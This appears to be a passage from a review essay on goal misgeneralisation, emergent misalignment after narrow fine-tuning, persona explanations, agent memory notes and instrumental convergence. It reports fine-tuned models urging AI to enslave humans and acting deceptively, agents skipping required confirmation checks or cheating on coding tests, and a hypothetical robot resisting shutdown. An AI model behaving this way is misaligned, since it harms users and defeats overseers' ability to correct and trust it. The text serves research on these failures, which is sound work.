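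The habit spread to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B went from choosing A 27% of the time to 77%. Given a choice between a harmful act and honest work, it chose the harmful act in 84% of samples when that was option A and never when it was option B. This was a single prompt, but the swap shows that the model chose by position rather than content.

Larger Qwen2.5 models kept their accuracy, which gives the objection some support. But Llama 3.1-8B failed despite being the second-largest model in the study, so size alone does not prevent the failure. Another 200 training steps with shuffled answers repaired only some of the models, and two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B models still chose A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions. All of the models are small by current standards, and choosing A is closer to a reflex than to a goal like reaching a coin. Still,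 the experiment shows that pretraining on text is not enough to rule out the failure.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) also treats ambiguous training data as a reason language models can learn the wrong motivations. It tests an extra training stage before fine-tuning that is meant to steer how a model generalises. This stage often helped, but it was less effective when it only described a behaviour and the fine-tuning contained no direct examples of it.

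### Training on the cases that tell goals apart

One remedy is to include training situations in which the intended and wrong goals lead to different behaviour, as with the randomly placed coins. But a developer who has not thought of the wrong goal will not know which situations those are. Shah and colleagues mention training several networks and asking a person whenever the networks disagree. That would have worked for many of the agents that had to choose between a green line and a yellow gem, but probably not for CoinRun, where agents with different seeds failed in the same way.

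*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a training process that searches for such situations. The method uses *regret*, the best possible score on a level minus the agent's expected score.

Ordinary training maximises the average score. Suppose a mouse has to find cheese, which is in the top left corner in 99% of the training mazes. If each maze is worth at most 1 point, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average. Training never finds the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 points of the optimum, this mouse is an acceptable result. Theorem 1 in the paper generalises the example. If the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the margin of error ε, some policy within ε of the best average score pursues the wrong goal perfectly after release.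 The theorem shows only that training could produce this policy.

*Minimax regret* training adds an adversary that selects the levels where the agent's regret, the gap between its score and the best possible score, is highest. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps choosing mazes where the cheese is away from where the mouse goes. According to Theorem 2, a policy within ε of the optimum for this training is also within ε of the best score on any mix of the available levels. When the agent can see the whole level, this follows because a perfect policy would have no regret anywhere, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore on every mix of levels.

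The researchers tested this in three small worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner. In another, it was usually on a dish, and the wrong goal was to reach the dish. The third was a version of keys and chests. With ordinary training, agents pursued the wrong goal in the corner and key worlds until about 10% of the training levels distinguished the two goals, and in the dish world until about 1% did. In the corner world, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of levels distinguished the goals. The best method, which also edited levels to create similar ones, succeeded in all three worlds even when only one level in 100,000 did.

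That method used a separate program to calculate the best possible score on each level, and real developers rarely have such a program. Without it, the adversary has to estimate regret from the highest score the agent has achieved on that level. In the key world, agents seldom achieved a high score by chance on the levels that mattered, so the estimates of regret were too low. With these estimates, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training.

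Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in unusual situations and that the training process can produce them. When no training level distinguished between the goals, the level-editing method worked only if its edits could create levels that did. The robot's makers would need a simulator that could produce snowy pavements beside cleared tram tracks, and no adversary could find the problem if the simulator had no trams.

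## Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

Developers *fine-tune* a language model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. This can also change how the model behaves in conversations that have nothing to do with those examples. The agents that ran past the coin, by contrast, had practised running to the right in every training level.

### Insecure code

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming requests paired with code that had undisclosed security flaws. Afterwards, the model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It said that AI should enslave humans, acted deceptively and gave malicious advice. The researchers named this *emergent misalignment*, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed examples.

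Most of the model's answers were still harmless. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that 20% were misaligned on eight questions that the original researchers had picked afterwards for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the better guide to how often the problem occurs, because nobody chose those questions for their results.

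Two control datasets help locate the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, so training on code was not enough to cause the misalignment. The other dataset kept the flawed code but presented it as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the broad misalignment then largely disappeared.

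One explanation, the *inference account*, treats the examples as evidence about what kind of author would write them. Suppose a helpful author is 1,000 times as likely as a malicious one before training, and a malicious author is 10 times as likely to hand over flawed code without a warning. Three such examples make the two authors equally likely, and six make the malicious one 1,000 times as likely. If the user has asked for flawed code to teach a class, both authors would supply it, so the odds don't change. Fine-tuning follows this calculation loosely at best, but the calculation shows how a stated purpose could matter more than the code.

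### Bird names from the nineteenth century

The same thing can happen with harmless examples. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asked for a bird species and the model gave a name used in the 19th century but not today. The model then often answered questions on other subjects as if it were living in that century. It said the United States had 38 states and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to name only Israeli dishes when asked for a dish, and it began to give partisan answers to political questions.

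A modern assistant would almost never answer with nothing but archaic bird names, so the examples fit a 19th-century speaker much better. They fit equally well a speaker who belongs to the 19th century only when the subject is birds. This is the problem of the sine and the polynomial again, because both rules agree on all the training data. Betley and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning roughly follows Bayes' rule:

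P(speaker | examples) ∝ P(examples | speaker) × P(speaker)

The first factor on the right is the same for both speakers, so any difference between them comes from the second. Pretraining included many texts by 19th-century speakers and presumably none by people who spoke as if they lived in that century only when discussing birds. The researchers offer this explanation after the fact. They have no general theory that would have predicted the result, and think one may be hard to find.

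*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) gives some direct evidence that training favours a broad rule for misbehaving over one limited to a single topic. The researchers could train a model to misbehave on one topic only, but they had to add an extra term to the training objective. The broad rule also fitted the training examples better and held up better when the researchers perturbed it.

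Fine-tuned models can also behave well in ordinary tests and misbehave only in particular contexts, as *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) notes.

### A persona from pretraining

The leading explanation of these results uses the idea of a *persona*, a pattern of behaviour in a language model that fits one character description across topics. Pretraining on human writing gives a model many personas, and later training makes a helpful assistant the default. In this explanation, narrow fine-tuning strengthens a different persona that the model had already learned.

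OpenAI researchers looked for such a persona inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was the most effective at making the original model misaligned when they activated it artificially. In pretraining text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat data, it responded to prompts meant to make the assistant take on a different persona.

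Changing a model's activity during training is a stronger test. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a small set of directions in the activity of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, and adding them to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. This shows that directions already present in a model can produce the misalignment, though the result covers only one model.

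Some models become misaligned without any change to their weights. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2026), models given a prompt with 16 narrow harmful examples gave misaligned answers to other questions between 1% and 24% of the time, depending on the model and the topic. The disposition was presumably already there, since 16 examples were enough to bring it out. The paper instead attributes the effect to a conflict between safety and following the context, and telling models to put safety first did reduce it.

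Tracing the persona back to particular texts has been less successful. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features in four open models. They found recurring stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on instructions and answers made from the same content did. This may be because the answers teach a model to speak as a villain, rather than just teaching it what villains are like.

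*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to keep different personas apart, in addition to making its default persona worse. The model would then play every character less distinctly.

### Distance from the training examples

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think the idea of an evil persona obscures a simpler pattern. They took 822 questions from a public chat dataset that a model could plausibly answer harmfully, and recorded each model's internal activity on them. They then fine-tuned the models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice. The further a question's activity had been from the average for the training questions, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers to it were. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model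 and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning.

Distance probably predicts the harmfulness of single answers less well than this correlation suggests. The researchers averaged the harmfulness scores over groups of up to 20 questions, which smooths out much of the variation, and reported the network layer where the correlation was strongest.

Their other experiments are harder to reconcile with a single evil persona. For example, rewriting the same bad medical advice as computer code made it much less effective at causing misalignment. Across the models and datasets they tried, changing only the format cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. They also looked for a common "misalignment direction" in the activity of Olmo-3.1-32B. The directions from medical and financial training were similar, but those from medical advice and insecure code were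 almost unrelated. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing the medical-advice direction lowered the rate to 1.3%.

Li and colleagues also prompted the original models to act evil, and found an average correlation with distance of only −0.08. They conclude that fine-tuning does something different from switching to a general evil persona. But that figure averages four models with values from −0.66 to +0.69, and in Olmo the prompted persona faded with distance just as much as the fine-tuned one.

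The harmful behaviour is much stronger near the training examples, which counts against a complete switch of character but is compatible with a persona that is stronger in some contexts than in others. The two accounts also differ partly in what they cover, since distance from the training examples predicts where harmful answers will appear, while the persona is supposed to explain why they take that form.

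### Too much training, or lost safety training

Schreiber and Goldstein suspect that developers could avoid most of the misalignment by stopping training sooner. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code. Only two became misaligned with both random seeds, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Copies saved during training showed that the models usually learned the coding task before becoming misaligned. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, an earlier copy was still aligned and had at least 90% of the skill.

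Early stopping worked much less well with reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, and none could keep 90% of the trained skill without becoming misaligned. The researchers point out that this advice is much closer in content to the test questions about harm and safety, which fits the finding about distance.

The loss of earlier safety training may contribute to these broad changes in behaviour, but the fine-tuning data clearly matter as well. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, models that were better aligned at the start tended to get worse by more, as might be expected if fine-tuning weakens safety training. But if nothing else were going on, a fine-tuned model should behave like the pretrained model from before safety training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared the two question by question, and on its larger question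 sets their harmlessness scores correlated at only about 0.3.

The role of model size is also uncertain. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on 13 datasets and found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility. The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least. This doesn't show that newer models are immune, because the fine-tuning method left much of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture untouched.

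### How close the training context is to the default persona

A behaviour trained under one set of instructions can also appear under another. OpenAI once rewarded a model for creature metaphors under a "nerdy" persona, and a chatbot then mentioned goblins in conversations where they did not belong. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a shared default persona influences a model's behaviour even when its instructions call for a different one. On this account, training under instructions close to the default changes the shared persona, so the behaviour spreads, while training under very different instructions has a more local effect.

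To test this, they fine-tuned two small models on four behaviours, including mentioning goblins and flattering users, under 15 different system prompts. (A system prompt is a standing instruction placed before the conversation.) This gave 120 fine-tuned models. They measured how narrowly each behaviour had spread as

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

A model that mentions goblins in 60% of answers under its training prompt and 10% elsewhere has a narrowness of 50 percentage points. The researchers also measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state before fine-tuning. Greater distance correlated with greater narrowness (average r = 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B).

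They then changed the distance directly by using ordinary web text to train a model to answer under a playful prompt as it would by default. Next, they trained it under the same prompt to cheat on coding tasks by passing the visible tests with wrong solutions. The cheating had a narrowness of 18.5 points without the first step and −0.1 with it, so after both steps the model cheated just as often under other prompts.

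The researchers also reduced the spread of a behaviour by penalising changes to the model's default answers. Qwen3-4B, trained to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", also mentioned them in 39.4% of answers under other prompts. With the penalty, this fell to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly. These interventions support the hypothesis better than the correlation does. Zhao and colleagues caution that distance can rank training prompts but cannot give a calibrated estimate of how far a behaviour will spread.

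### Predicting the rate on other topics

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a relationship that does give such estimates, at least between topics. Let p_in be the share of a model's answers that show the trained behaviour on the training topic, and p_out the share on some other topic. Then

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_in)

The probit function, Φ⁻¹, turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve. It turns 50% into 0 and 84% into about 1, because 84% of the area under the curve lies below one standard deviation above the mean. The intercept α and the slope β depend on the pair of topics.

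Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6 for medical advice and cooking. If 84% of a model's medical answers are unsafe, the right-hand side is −0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.1, and about 54% of the curve lies below 0.1. The model should therefore give unsafe answers to about 54% of cooking questions. The table also shows the result for a slope of 0.3.

| Unsafe medical answers | Unsafe cooking answers, slope 0.6 | Unsafe cooking answers, slope 0.3 |
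|---|---|---|
| 16% | 14% | 21% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 54% | 42% |
| 98% | 77% | 55% |

Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice or to flatter users excessively. For each of 14 pairs of topics, a single line fitted the results from all five models well, with R² of at least 0.9, where 1 means the line accounts for all the variation. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the usual penalties on large weights moved models along the line but hardly changed the line. Adjusting these settings can therefore reduce the spread of unsafe advice mainly by making the model learn less of it.

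The line fits less well for models that were not used to draw it. When the researchers fitted it to four models and predicted the fifth, the median R² was 0.94 for flattery but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. A prediction can go wrong when one model differs from the others. After training on extreme sports, the slope for medical questions was between 0.39 and 0.66 in four models but only 0.16 in OLMo-3-7B.

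Mukherjee and colleagues found that unsafe advice had a lower slope when they trained only the last three layers than when they trained only the first three, in all ten pairs of topics. As the table shows, a lower slope with the same intercept reduces the spread to new topics only once the model has learned the behaviour well. The choice of layers made little difference to flattery, which appeared about as often on new topics as on the training topic.

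The line is usable only after someone has measured other models on both topics. The experiments also covered only kinds of advice, so a shared line for medicine and cooking is little evidence of whether a model trained on insecure code will advocate enslaving people.

### Good behaviour can spread too

If training on bad medical advice can make a model behave worse in general, training on good advice might make it behave better. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations and rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They trained a comparison model on only the usual data, with the same amount of computing power.

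The first model did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and benefit, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It was significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on 3. In a narrower version of the experiment, all the new conversations were about health. That model did better on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%.

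When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on any of the ten tests they checked, so the conversations alone were not enough. More frequent refusals explain only part of the gain, since even when neither model refused, the trained model did better on 19 of 20 tests. It refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, up from 13.2%, and 2.7% in everyday conversations, up from 1.5%.

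It is less clear how broadly the good behaviour generalised. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a test of deception and a reward for truthfulness may depend on the same tendency, even if one is about code and the other about medicine. They also found that later training on bad medical advice did less damage to the model with beneficial traits. But the comparison model in that experiment had no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

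Training a model on descriptions of good behaviour had much less effect than training it to behave well. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an experiment with three copies of a model similar to o4-mini. Between pretraining and reasoning training, one copy was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose well, another on the same number about AI systems that choose badly, and the third on neither. On multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents, the first copy did best and the second did worst. The gap was smaller on questions from a textbook, which were slightly less similar to the documents.

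In more realistic conversations, the copies trained on good and bad examples mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On tests where the models acted as agents, the three averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that any document about alignment may make the subject more prominent to a model, whether the document shows good or bad behaviour. Together with Vetter and colleagues' finding about villain stories, these results suggest that behaviour spreads more readily from a model's own trained answers than from documents describing someone else's behaviour.

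### What a misalignment rate measures

Most of these studies use another language model to judge the answers. According to *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge*, a common rule counts an answer as misaligned if the judge scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. If the company behind the judge changes or withdraws it, other researchers may be unable to reproduce the rate of misaligned answers.

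Different judges tend to rank answers similarly. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), the scores of two newer judges each correlated with GPT-4o's at about 0.95, although one of them labelled fewer answers misaligned. But judges that agree can still be wrong. When Li and colleagues scored 200 answers by hand, their scores correlated with their judge's at only 0.60.

A judge can also mistake other changes for misalignment. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* (Hao and Andrews, 2026) describes a model trained on fiction that answered serious questions in the style of a story, and the judge marked those answers as misaligned. Another answer got the same label because the model knew too little about electrical outlets. Fine-tuning often makes models less capable. Ministral-3-14B, the model that changed most in the tests by Domingues and colleagues, also lost 6.7 percentage points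 on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence.

A single rate also doesn't show what kind of harm a model does. Domingues and colleagues scored eight behaviours separately, from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). Among pairs of fine-tuned models with the same rate on the original eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a 0% rate on those questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination.

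These problems make it risky to compare rates from different studies. They matter less in experiments that use one judge throughout and include a harmless control, such as the security-course experiment, where both datasets contained the same flawed code.

### Whether a new persona is a new goal

The model trained on old bird names answered many questions as if it were in the 19th century, but its answers did not work towards any outcome. This shows that a model's persona can change without the model gaining a new behavioural goal.

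The harmful models are a closer case, because a character who wants to hurt people has a goal. But saying that AI should enslave humans is different from acting to make that happen, and most of these experiments recorded only answers to questions. The original model had a misalignment rate of 6%, so it did not reliably bring about any harmful outcome. Harmful answers also became rarer far from the training examples, which suggests something less steady than a goal.

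Some evidence suggests that a consistent change underlies the broad shift in behaviour. *Misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful* found that models' ratings of their own harmfulness rose and fell with their actual harmfulness across 15 variants, and that their answers to a questionnaire on moral values reversed. But when the researchers retrained the smaller models to behave well, the models' self-ratings often recovered before their behaviour did, so a model's description of itself is weak evidence of what it will do.

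The harmful persona differs from the thief that a language model plays at a user's request, because it can appear without being asked for and return in every new conversation. To find out whether the persona amounts to a behavioural goal, researchers could give the model tools and a range of tasks in which harming the user requires different actions each time. If the model kept finding other ways to cause the same harm when researchers blocked the easiest one, it would have a goal in the same sense as the agents that avoided every obstacle on the way to the wrong end of the level.

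That goal would be new to the developers and absent from the fine-tuning examples, but on the persona account it would reflect what the model had already learned in pretraining about how such characters behave.

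## Why forming a new goal differs from extrapolating

*Emergent goal formation* means that a system comes to have a goal that its designers did not give it and that guides its actions across situations. A robot that meets snow for the first time may do things it has never done before, but if it drives exactly as it used to once the snow melts, it is hard to say that the snow gave it a goal. An emergent goal could come from training, from working out how to reach another goal, or from something that changes after release, such as the notes an agent keeps.

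### Goals learned in training

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an *optimiser* if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. An image classifier usually isn't an optimiser either, but the training algorithm that produced it is, because it searches for weights that score well on the developers' objective.

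The network that training produces could also be an optimiser, with an objective of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call this a *mesa-optimiser*, and others call it an inner optimiser. Its search would be part of the network's ordinary computation, not the work of a separate agent inside the network.

Developers don't specify the inner objective, and pursuing it only has to produce good performance in training. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching a door, and every door in its training mazes is red. An agent that searches for routes to red things earns as much reward as one that searches for routes to doors. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it would still plan routes well, but they would lead to the furniture. The reward no longer affects what the agent does once training has ended, so Hubinger and colleagues expect an inner optimiser's behaviour in new settings to follow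 its inner objective more reliably than the developers' objective.

The experiments with coins and cheese look much like this, but they can't show that the agents were inner optimisers. An agent that runs right and jumps over obstacles might be searching for a route, or it might be applying two simple rules. Only evidence from inside the network could distinguish between these, and one of the closer examples of such evidence comes from a chess network that processes positions several moves ahead.

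Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, give three reasons to expect inner optimisers in capable systems: a search procedure can take up less room in a network than a separate response to every situation, it adapts better when training environments vary a lot, and some tasks are hard to do without planning. These reasons are plausible, but they concern what we would expect training to favour, and Hubinger and colleagues say the conditions that produce inner optimisers are very poorly understood. Hubinger and colleagues are also unsure whether a system needs internal search to pursue a coherent objective.

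### Goals derived from other goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals from being modified, unless something explicitly counteracted these tendencies. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) illustrates the argument with a chess robot that values only winning games. The robot can't win games if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it.

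Suppose the robot would win 1,000 games next year if left running, but there is a 10% chance that its owners will unplug it before it plays any. Suppose also that it could prevent this, but would then win 20 fewer games. It can expect 900 wins if it does nothing and 980 if it resists, so a robot that cares only about winning will resist. But if it also cares about its owners' wishes, and counts resisting them as worse than winning 80 fewer games, it will let them unplug it.

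Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the general claim the *instrumental convergence thesis*. The thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals, because these would help an agent to reach a wide range of *final goals*, the goals it pursues for their own sake. Examples of intermediate goals are staying in existence and keeping one's final goals unchanged, since an agent that stops wanting something will probably stop working towards it.

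Bostrom adds that this applies only to final goals, since an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more. If the delivery robot heads for the tram tracks only because it can get parcels through there, it should stop doing so once the pavements are clear. The agent that hoarded keys did not adjust its behaviour in this way.

### Goals that change after release

Developers can also change what a system pursues by training it further, and fine-tuning on flawed code or bad medical advice might have this effect. If an agent writes notes to itself, its goals can change without training, because the notes become input to its later decisions. Earlier text in a long session can have the same effect until the session ends.

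| | What changes | When | What would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | Only the input | Whenever an unfamiliar input arrives | The old behaviour returns as soon as the old inputs do |
| Inner optimiser | The weights | During training | A search inside the network, and an objective that redirects the search when researchers alter it |
| Instrumental goal | The plan | When the agent works out what would help | The agent drops the goal once it no longer helps |
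| Later training, memory or context | The weights, the notes or the text of the session | After the original training | Familiar inputs now lead to different behaviour, and restoring the old weights or deleting the text reverses it |

The evidence in the last column is hard to obtain. An agent that stops going to the tracks when the pavements are clear may have had an instrumental goal, or it may be following the rule "go to the brightest clear surface", which involves no planning.

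### The argument by premises

The case for keeping extrapolation apart from goal formation can be set out in five steps:

1. With fixed weights and no memory, a model is a fixed function from inputs to outputs.
2. Extrapolation applies that function to an unfamiliar input.
3. Applying a function does not change it.
4. Forming a goal requires a lasting change in what steers the system's actions.
5. Therefore, extrapolation alone forms no goal.

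Random choice makes little difference to this, because a language model that picks its next word by chance still uses a fixed function to compute the probability of each word. The more serious doubts are about memory and about whether a goal can form without any lasting change.

Ngo and colleagues assume for simplicity that developers train a system, release it and do not train it again. Many agents in use fit that description and still have memory. We can write such an agent as

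action = f(x, m)

next memory = u(x, m)

where x is what the agent observes now and m is what it has stored. The weights determine f and u, and neither changes after release. If m also stays the same, a given observation always leads to the same action, or to the same probabilities. If m changes, the agent may act differently on every observation it ever makes again.

A language model has some memory even within a single session, because it reads its own earlier text. If it writes "first, get to the tracks" at the start of a task, that sentence can influence thousands of later steps. The plan disappears when the session ends, which is a reason not to call it lasting. But some agents now work for days on one task, and there is no obvious length of time at which a plan becomes a goal.

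### Notes that outlast the task

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, November 2026) tested what happens when agents with fixed weights carry notes from one session to the next. An agent first did a routine coding chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user said it needn't keep asking, and the agent then wrote a note for future sessions. The study used 20 chores and six phrasings of the user's complaint.

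In a new session, the same model received the note along with a much more serious task, such as a large payment to an account that nobody had verified. When they had no notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check less than 1% of the time. With notes, Sonnet did so 66–81% of the time and Opus 35–58%, depending on the kind of task. The effect was about as large in everyday tasks as in coding tasks, although all the notes came from coding.

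Liang and colleagues distinguish between an agent writing a note that is broader than what the user said and an agent reading a note too broadly. Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the instruction they were based on. Agents that received the full transcript of the earlier session instead of a note still acted unsafely in 10–60% of cases, so reading too broadly can cause harm even when the memory is accurate.

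In another version, the user said "you should prioritize speed here" and did not mention confirmation. Between 77% and 99% of the resulting notes, depending on the model, recorded speed as a standing goal, according to a language model judge. Only 32 of 575 notes tied it to the task at hand. These notes led Sonnet to skip the necessary confirmation in more than half of the serious tasks.

On a strict reading, the argument still holds here, because it applies only to models without memory. The weights stayed the same, and the model applied a fixed function to an input that now included a note. But an agent consists of a model and its memory, so the agent did change. Extrapolation also contributed to that change, because the model generalised badly from one request to hurry. Without the note, the mistake would have ended with that session instead of carrying over into every later one.

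It is less clear that the agents acquired a *goal*. The judge classified the wording of the notes, and skipping checks is closer to a habit than to an outcome that an agent works towards. The evidence would be stronger if an agent that could not skip the checks found another way to save time. The study is also a limited guide to ordinary use, because it used scenarios designed to reveal harmful effects, loaded the notes automatically, and tested mostly Claude models. In a related test, notes from legitimate repairs to out-of-date software tests raised Claude Opus 4.8's rate of cheating on impossible coding tasks from 29% to 74%, but hardly affected Claude Fable 5.

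### Goals that stay hidden until conditions change

Suppose training leaves the delivery robot with a tendency to seek out tram tracks whenever it sees snow. No test in the dry city reveals this tendency, but in its first snow the robot reliably goes to the tracks. It has no memory and its weights have not changed. Did it form a goal that day?

According to the argument, the robot did not form a new goal in the snow, because nothing in the robot changed. The goal dates from training, and the snow revealed it. This account also seems natural for the agent that ran past the coin, which had practised running right in every training level. It seems less natural for the robot, which never practised seeking tracks and whose tendency to seek them might be an accident of how its network extrapolates beyond its training data.

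A fixed function has a response to every possible input, so in a sense everything a model with fixed weights will ever do was already there when training ended. The premise that forming a goal requires a lasting change is then true partly because of how we have chosen to define "forming". Someone who judges a system's goals only by what it does in situations it actually meets could say that the robot acquired a goal in the snow.

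That is mostly a dispute about words, but when the tendency arose matters in practice, as it did with the coin. Before release, testers can look for a tendency that came from training, but they cannot find one that the robot later acquires from a note, so operators have to check the notes.

Instrumental goals cause a bigger problem, because extrapolation alone can give a planner a new one. A robot with the fixed aim of delivering parcels might plan each move afresh from its latest camera image. In the snow, it works out each time that the tracks are the quickest way through. Using the tracks is now a subgoal that it never had in the dry city, although neither its weights nor any memory has changed.

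The argument therefore needs to be about final goals. If a system has fixed weights and no memory, extrapolation can reveal a final goal that training produced or lead a planner to new means of reaching it, but it does not give the system a new final goal. This conclusion is narrower than the original one, and it allows for a good deal of surprising behaviour, including new means that could do more damage than a new goal would.

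### Instrumental answers over the course of training

If instrumental goals are useful for almost any purpose, we might expect a model to show more signs of them as training makes it better at pursuing an objective. In October 2026, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson tested this in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, using OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies from many stages of its training.

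The model learned first by imitating example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The researchers gave 16 copies the same 76 tasks from a benchmark called InstrumentalEval. The tasks test for reasoning about evading shutdown, hacking computers, making copies of oneself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deceiving people. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of at least 0.5 as instrumental. They then had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge the same answers.

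| Stage of training | Instrumental answers | Agreement between the judges |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 25.0% | 75% |
| After learning from pairs | 38.2% | 64% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 175 | 34.2% | 66% |
| Step 200 | 46.1% | 55% |
| Step 275 | 38.2% | 62% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% | 78% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 88% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe the rate as rising early in reinforcement learning and falling later. The fall is better supported than the rise. Between the first copy and the last, 13 tasks stopped producing instrumental answers and only 3 started. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would happen about 2% of the time. Most of the rise took place before reinforcement learning began. The peak of 46.1% comes from a single copy, and the copies on either side had lower rates. The judges also agreed least on that copy,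 barely more than half the time.

Each task is worth 1.3 percentage points, so small differences between copies mean little. The study covers one model family. A larger OLMo-3 model's score also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%, but the researchers tested only two copies of it. They also limited every answer to 1,024 tokens. Some later copies may have reasoned at greater length and reached the limit before writing the part that a judge would have marked, but this is a guess.

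The tasks encourage some of the behaviour they are used to measure. In one, the model is organising a climate conference that sceptics plan to attend, and is asked about steps that people might not immediately notice. The researchers checked whether harmful wording like this explained the decline and found that it did not, at least in a simple linear way.

Alparslan and colleagues suggest that the rate of instrumental answers may have fallen because a program that checks sums gives a model little reason to acquire resources or avoid shutdown. They note that training could also have made the model less likely to express such reasoning without removing whatever produced it. They also say that an instrumental answer does not establish an internal goal. By the same reasoning, the model could still have such a goal even though it gives these answers less often. The result does count against the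 prediction that reinforcement learning always makes instrumental reasoning more common.

### Two readings of goal misgeneralisation

Pierucci and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that goal misgeneralisation studies are the most direct empirical evidence for "spontaneous goal emergence". They conclude that capable models can acquire internal goals their developers did not intend, based on the experiments with the coin, the cheese and the keys and on research in which larger language models had more coherent preferences.

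The experiments support this claim well if "spontaneous" means only that nobody chose the goal. They are poor evidence that goals arise in new situations, because nearly all the agents had stopped learning before the tests. Most of the evidence is also about the agents' behaviour, so it gives limited support for calling the goals "internal".

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, approaches the same experiments from the other side. The June paper asks whether they support the claim that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad distinguishes three claims that writers often run together:

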